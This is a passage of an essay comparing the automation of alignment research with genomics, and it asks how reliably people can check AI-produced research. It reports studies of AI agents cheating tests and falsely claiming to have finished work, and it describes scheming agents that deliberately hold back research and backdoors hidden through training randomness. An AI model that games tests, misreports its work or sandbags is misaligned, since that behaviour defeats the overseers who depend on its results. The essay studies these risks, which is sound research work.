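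The prediction fails if teams with such a collection spend as long on each result and withdraw as many conclusions as teams without one.

### Cost shares will hide the limit

Spending records leave out work that nobody did, such as further research on the Toronto families who got no diagnosis. Some costs also fall outside the laboratory's accounts. Genomes2People's *The true cost of whole genome sequencing* points out that costs continue after the interpretation of even a few hundred genes.

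Records of how alignment researchers spend their time could mislead in the same way. *Alignment is not solved* says that researchers spend a very small fraction of their time on decisions based on research taste, their sense of which questions are worth pursuing. Leike therefore expects a team to get far more done if AI handles all the engineering, even if taste remains hard to automate.

But an activity that takes little time can still strongly affect how much useful work gets done. Suppose that choosing a question takes one hour of a 50-hour study, and that one chosen question in ten proves worth answering. A team with 2,000 hours a year would get four useful results. If choosing took no time, the team would still get about four. If it chose better, so that one question in five proved worth answering, it would get eight.

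Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, considers this kind of judgement, turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which of them matter, to be the main bottleneck already. He doesn't expect AI to replace people in this work before the autumn of 2027. Leike suggests letting agents try many ideas and filtering the results. That could make up for poor taste, but it shifts the work to filtering. In the opening example, each extra study needs ten hours of checking, so the approach helps only if a quick test can discard most of the results.

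The prediction would be wrong if cheap agents led researchers to take up neglected questions as readily as popular ones. But when biologists got easy access to the list of human genes, most kept studying the proteins they already knew.

### Where the comparison may fail

No sequencing machine could interpret its own reads. Research agents can write code, read transcripts and criticise papers, so AI may make checking cheaper too. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) presents an economic model of this race. Its readers have limited attention and use an author's reputation to decide what to check. They ignore authors with a low reputation, trust those with a high one without checking, and check the ones in between. The size of the middle group depends on the cost of writing divided by the cost of checking:

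- If only writing gets cheaper, the middle group shrinks from both sides until almost nobody's work is checked.
- If both costs fall at the same rate, the ratio stays the same and so does the group.
- If the cost of checking falls twice as fast, the group grows. In the model's worked example, readers check every paper once writing costs half as much as before and checking a quarter.

Nobody has measured which case fits alignment research. According to Leike, Claude already does most of the transcript reading at Anthropic. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites a survey of scientists who save time by using AI, in which 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. The survey doesn't cover scientists for whom AI saves no time. Even a short answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, and *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) warns that better models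 also add to the work, because they produce more interconnected material and take researchers into fields they don't know.

The sequencing comparison appears in *The Epistemic Ceiling*, an essay about biology. The essay treats AI analysis as almost free but argues that a limit remains, because the tools for establishing what is true in living systems have not become similarly cheap. If that argument also holds for AI models, cheap analysis would move the limit but not remove it.

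A cheap check is also less useful if it misses the errors that matter. Laboratories know roughly how often a sequencing machine misreads a letter, and the rate doesn't depend on what the doctor hopes to find. Even so, geneticists' software long treated those errors as independent when many shared a cause. Research agents are harder to check. Developers train them partly on human approval, which, Bowkis and colleagues argue, tends to remove the mistakes people notice and leave the ones they miss. They report that on coding tasks with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Those tasks are deliberately extreme, so the figures don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. But some alignment questions may also have no answer, and an agent working on one would be under similar pressure.

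Agents can also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that stores a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming. A scheming agent could also hold back good research on purpose, and reviewers can't easily detect that by checking the results they are given.

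Genomics also had a stable subject, since a variant that specialists classified in 2015 is the same variant today. By contrast, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, and was on Opus 4.7 by April 2026, so a finding about one model may be out of date before anyone has checked it. This weakens the prediction about reference collections. Suppose a collection takes 1,000 hours to build and saves two hours per study. It would take 500 studies to recover that time, which is about two and a half years of work for the team in the opening example, or about three months for ten such teams. A collection tied to one generation of models is therefore worth building only if many groups use it, while a method that works on any model lasts longer.

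In another respect alignment researchers are better off than geneticists, because they can copy a model exactly, rerun the same conversation with one internal part changed, and observe the effect. Carlsmith considers the field unusually well placed among empirical sciences for this reason, and because its experiments run at the speed of computers. Claussnitzer's team edited the suspected obesity variant in living cells, and the equivalent experiment on a small open model might take a day. Interpretation in genomics was slow in large part because biological experiments are slow, and alignment research doesn't have that constraint.

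The time available may matter more than any of this. Geneticists have had more than fifteen years since the price of sequencing collapsed. The shared rules for classifying variants and the first very large database of exomes both arrived around 2015, seven years after the collapse. Uninterpreted genomes could be stored until someone knew more. A company deciding whether to release a model can't wait that long, and if it wrongly concludes that the model is safe, the model may do harm before anyone finds the mistake.

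Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies also want to automate biology and other sciences, which gives them a commercial reason to get better at evaluating research done by AI. But he warns that they may improve too late, after using AI to speed up AI development.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

How far agents can speed up alignment research depends on how much effort it takes to judge their work. Leike set out the optimistic view in 2022, while he was at OpenAI, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. His argument has four steps:

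1. People don't have to work out how to align a vastly superhuman system themselves. They only need a system that can make more progress on alignment than they can.
2. In most fields, evaluating work is easier than producing it.
3. This is probably true of alignment research.
4. People can therefore leave most of the producing to AI and spend their time on evaluation.

He supports the second step with many examples. Some mathematical puzzles are hard to solve, but anyone can check a solution quickly. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Buyers can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers can judge staff without redoing their work.

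His evidence for research comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet two committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. If those hours applied to alignment research, the ceiling in the opening example would be about 84 times (1,012 total hours divided by 12 hours of review) instead of 5.

The 77% agreement between committees is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted about a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.39, lower than the 0.52 that Stanford's specialists reached when they classified variants. Reviewers also rarely rerun a paper's experiments. Twelve hours of their time produces an opinion on whether the paper deserves publication, which is not enough for a safety decision.

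Leike named several exceptions to his claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. An author who wants to deceive can make flaws very hard to find. For example, someone can plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trick will miss it. Evaluation may also be no easier when the reviewer can't test the work. If code might contain an attack, nobody can safely run it, and rewriting it may be easier than finding the flaw.

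In further support of the third step, he argues that if nobody could evaluate alignment research, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, so human researchers would be stuck too. That seems right, but a field can take a long time to recognise which of its work is good. Reviewers passed many candidate-gene studies of depression, and it took larger samples, not just careful reading, to show that the findings were unreliable.

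John Wentworth, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), starts from the buyer. He recalls a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. His argument is that:

- a client who doesn't understand the problem can't ask for the right thing, or tell a real expert from a confident fraud;
- people who hand alignment research to AI would be such clients;
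- they often wouldn't notice the failure, so they couldn't fix it by trying again.

For example, someone might ask a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of its plan. A colleague inspects the model's internals, sees no deception, and concludes that the answer is reliable. But the model may only be predicting what text usually follows such a question, in which case the answer has nothing to do with the plan.

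Better software could prevent some of these mistakes, but its designers would first need to know which mistakes to expect. Wentworth therefore advises people to learn more about alignment themselves, and thinks even partial understanding helps.

A review printed below Wentworth's post objects that he doesn't address the main reason for hope, that people can understand an idea more easily than they can invent it. If they couldn't, even a correct solution to alignment would persuade nobody. The reviewer still accepts that a reckless company could ask its own AI for advice and go ahead with a reckless plan.

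One example in Leike's essay supports Wentworth. Shoppers can't test nutritional supplements without expensive laboratory equipment, and the market is full of products that don't do what they claim. Leike and Wentworth agree that buyers who can't test a product get poor ones, but they differ on how often alignment researchers will be in that position.

Carlsmith's answer is more useful than a yes or no because he sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The last column of the table below adds the closest example from genomics.

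| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment research | Nearest case in genomics |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score | Reducing how often a model flatters its users | Variant calling |
| "Normal science" | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding that a model trained to write insecure code misbehaves in other ways | How the FTO variant affects fat cells |
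| "Conceptual" | Thinking and arguing | Judging an overall strategy that nobody can test yet | What should count as a function in ENCODE |

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science, including biology, and a poor one in conceptual fields such as philosophy. The history of genomics supports his view of biology, but only over long periods, because some corrections took a decade or more.

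He doesn't expect researchers to need major conceptual advances before they can build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best people. He plans to automate the experimental work first, then use large amounts of it to improve the methods for evaluating everything else. Those methods include studying how a result was produced as well as the result itself, because a reviewer has to know something about the author. For example, a detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one, but the same alibi would be weaker evidence from a far more capable suspect.

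A critic commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that some answers can't be checked even when experiments are possible. For example, a person can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper lacks a key idea, but has nothing specific to check if the reviewer finds nothing missing. Carlsmith answered that other sciences face much the same difficulty, so companies will work on it anyway.

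Genetic testing has the same asymmetry. A doctor can check a reported harmful variant against the patient's symptoms. A negative result is much harder to check, because the responsible variant may lie in a region that the reads don't reach. Leike's principle therefore holds better when agents look for faults in a model than when they conclude that it has none, which is the conclusion a developer needs before a release.

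### Replies from 2026

*Alignment is not solved* makes a narrower claim than Leike did in 2022. He still calls superhuman alignment unsolved, but he argues that people will be able to read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher because alignment research is their own field.

A commenter on the essay raised three objections. First, human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and copies of one model would not. Second, judgement runs through every part of research, down to which graph an agent draws and which odd result it mentions, so nobody can separate it out and check it. Third, errors of judgement may become more common as models surpass people, because training will have fewer human examples and will depend more on people's preferences, which are a less reliable guide. Leike accepted the first objection and expects people to keep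 evaluating the important results for some time. To the second, he replied that most of the small judgements don't matter much. That may well be true, but someone has to know which ones do, and the important results would still have to wait for people to evaluate them. He wasn't sure what the commenter meant by the third, but he thought that an AI researcher at the human level wouldn't have to go far beyond human ability, so developers could collect training examples from alignment researchers. He leaves the step well beyond that level to the automated researcher.

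Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on trial and error to correct the remaining mistakes. Physicists could be wrong for decades without serious harm about the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory ruled it out. In alignment, an over-optimistic safety assessment may lead a company to release a dangerous model, so the judgement has to be good the first time. Agents may also offer arguments that people can't follow, or cite so many related studies that no reviewer can work out which ones depend on the same assumption.

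Their reply is mostly argument and invented cases, because nobody yet has a good measure of how often agents make such errors. To get one, they suggest that researchers could give an agent the records of a partly completed stage of a finished project that the model has never seen, and compare what it does next with what people did. Researchers could also plant errors in a collection of papers and count how many get past reviewers who have AI help. Carlsmith proposes a similar test, in which physicists from outside string theory use AI to try to reproduce string theory results withheld from the model's training data.

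These experiments would provide something like a truth set for judgement. A team could measure how much time AI assistance saves a reviewer and how many errors it lets through, and replace the ten hours in the opening example with a measured figure. But the tests can only use questions whose answers somebody already knows. Bowkis and colleagues accept that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones.
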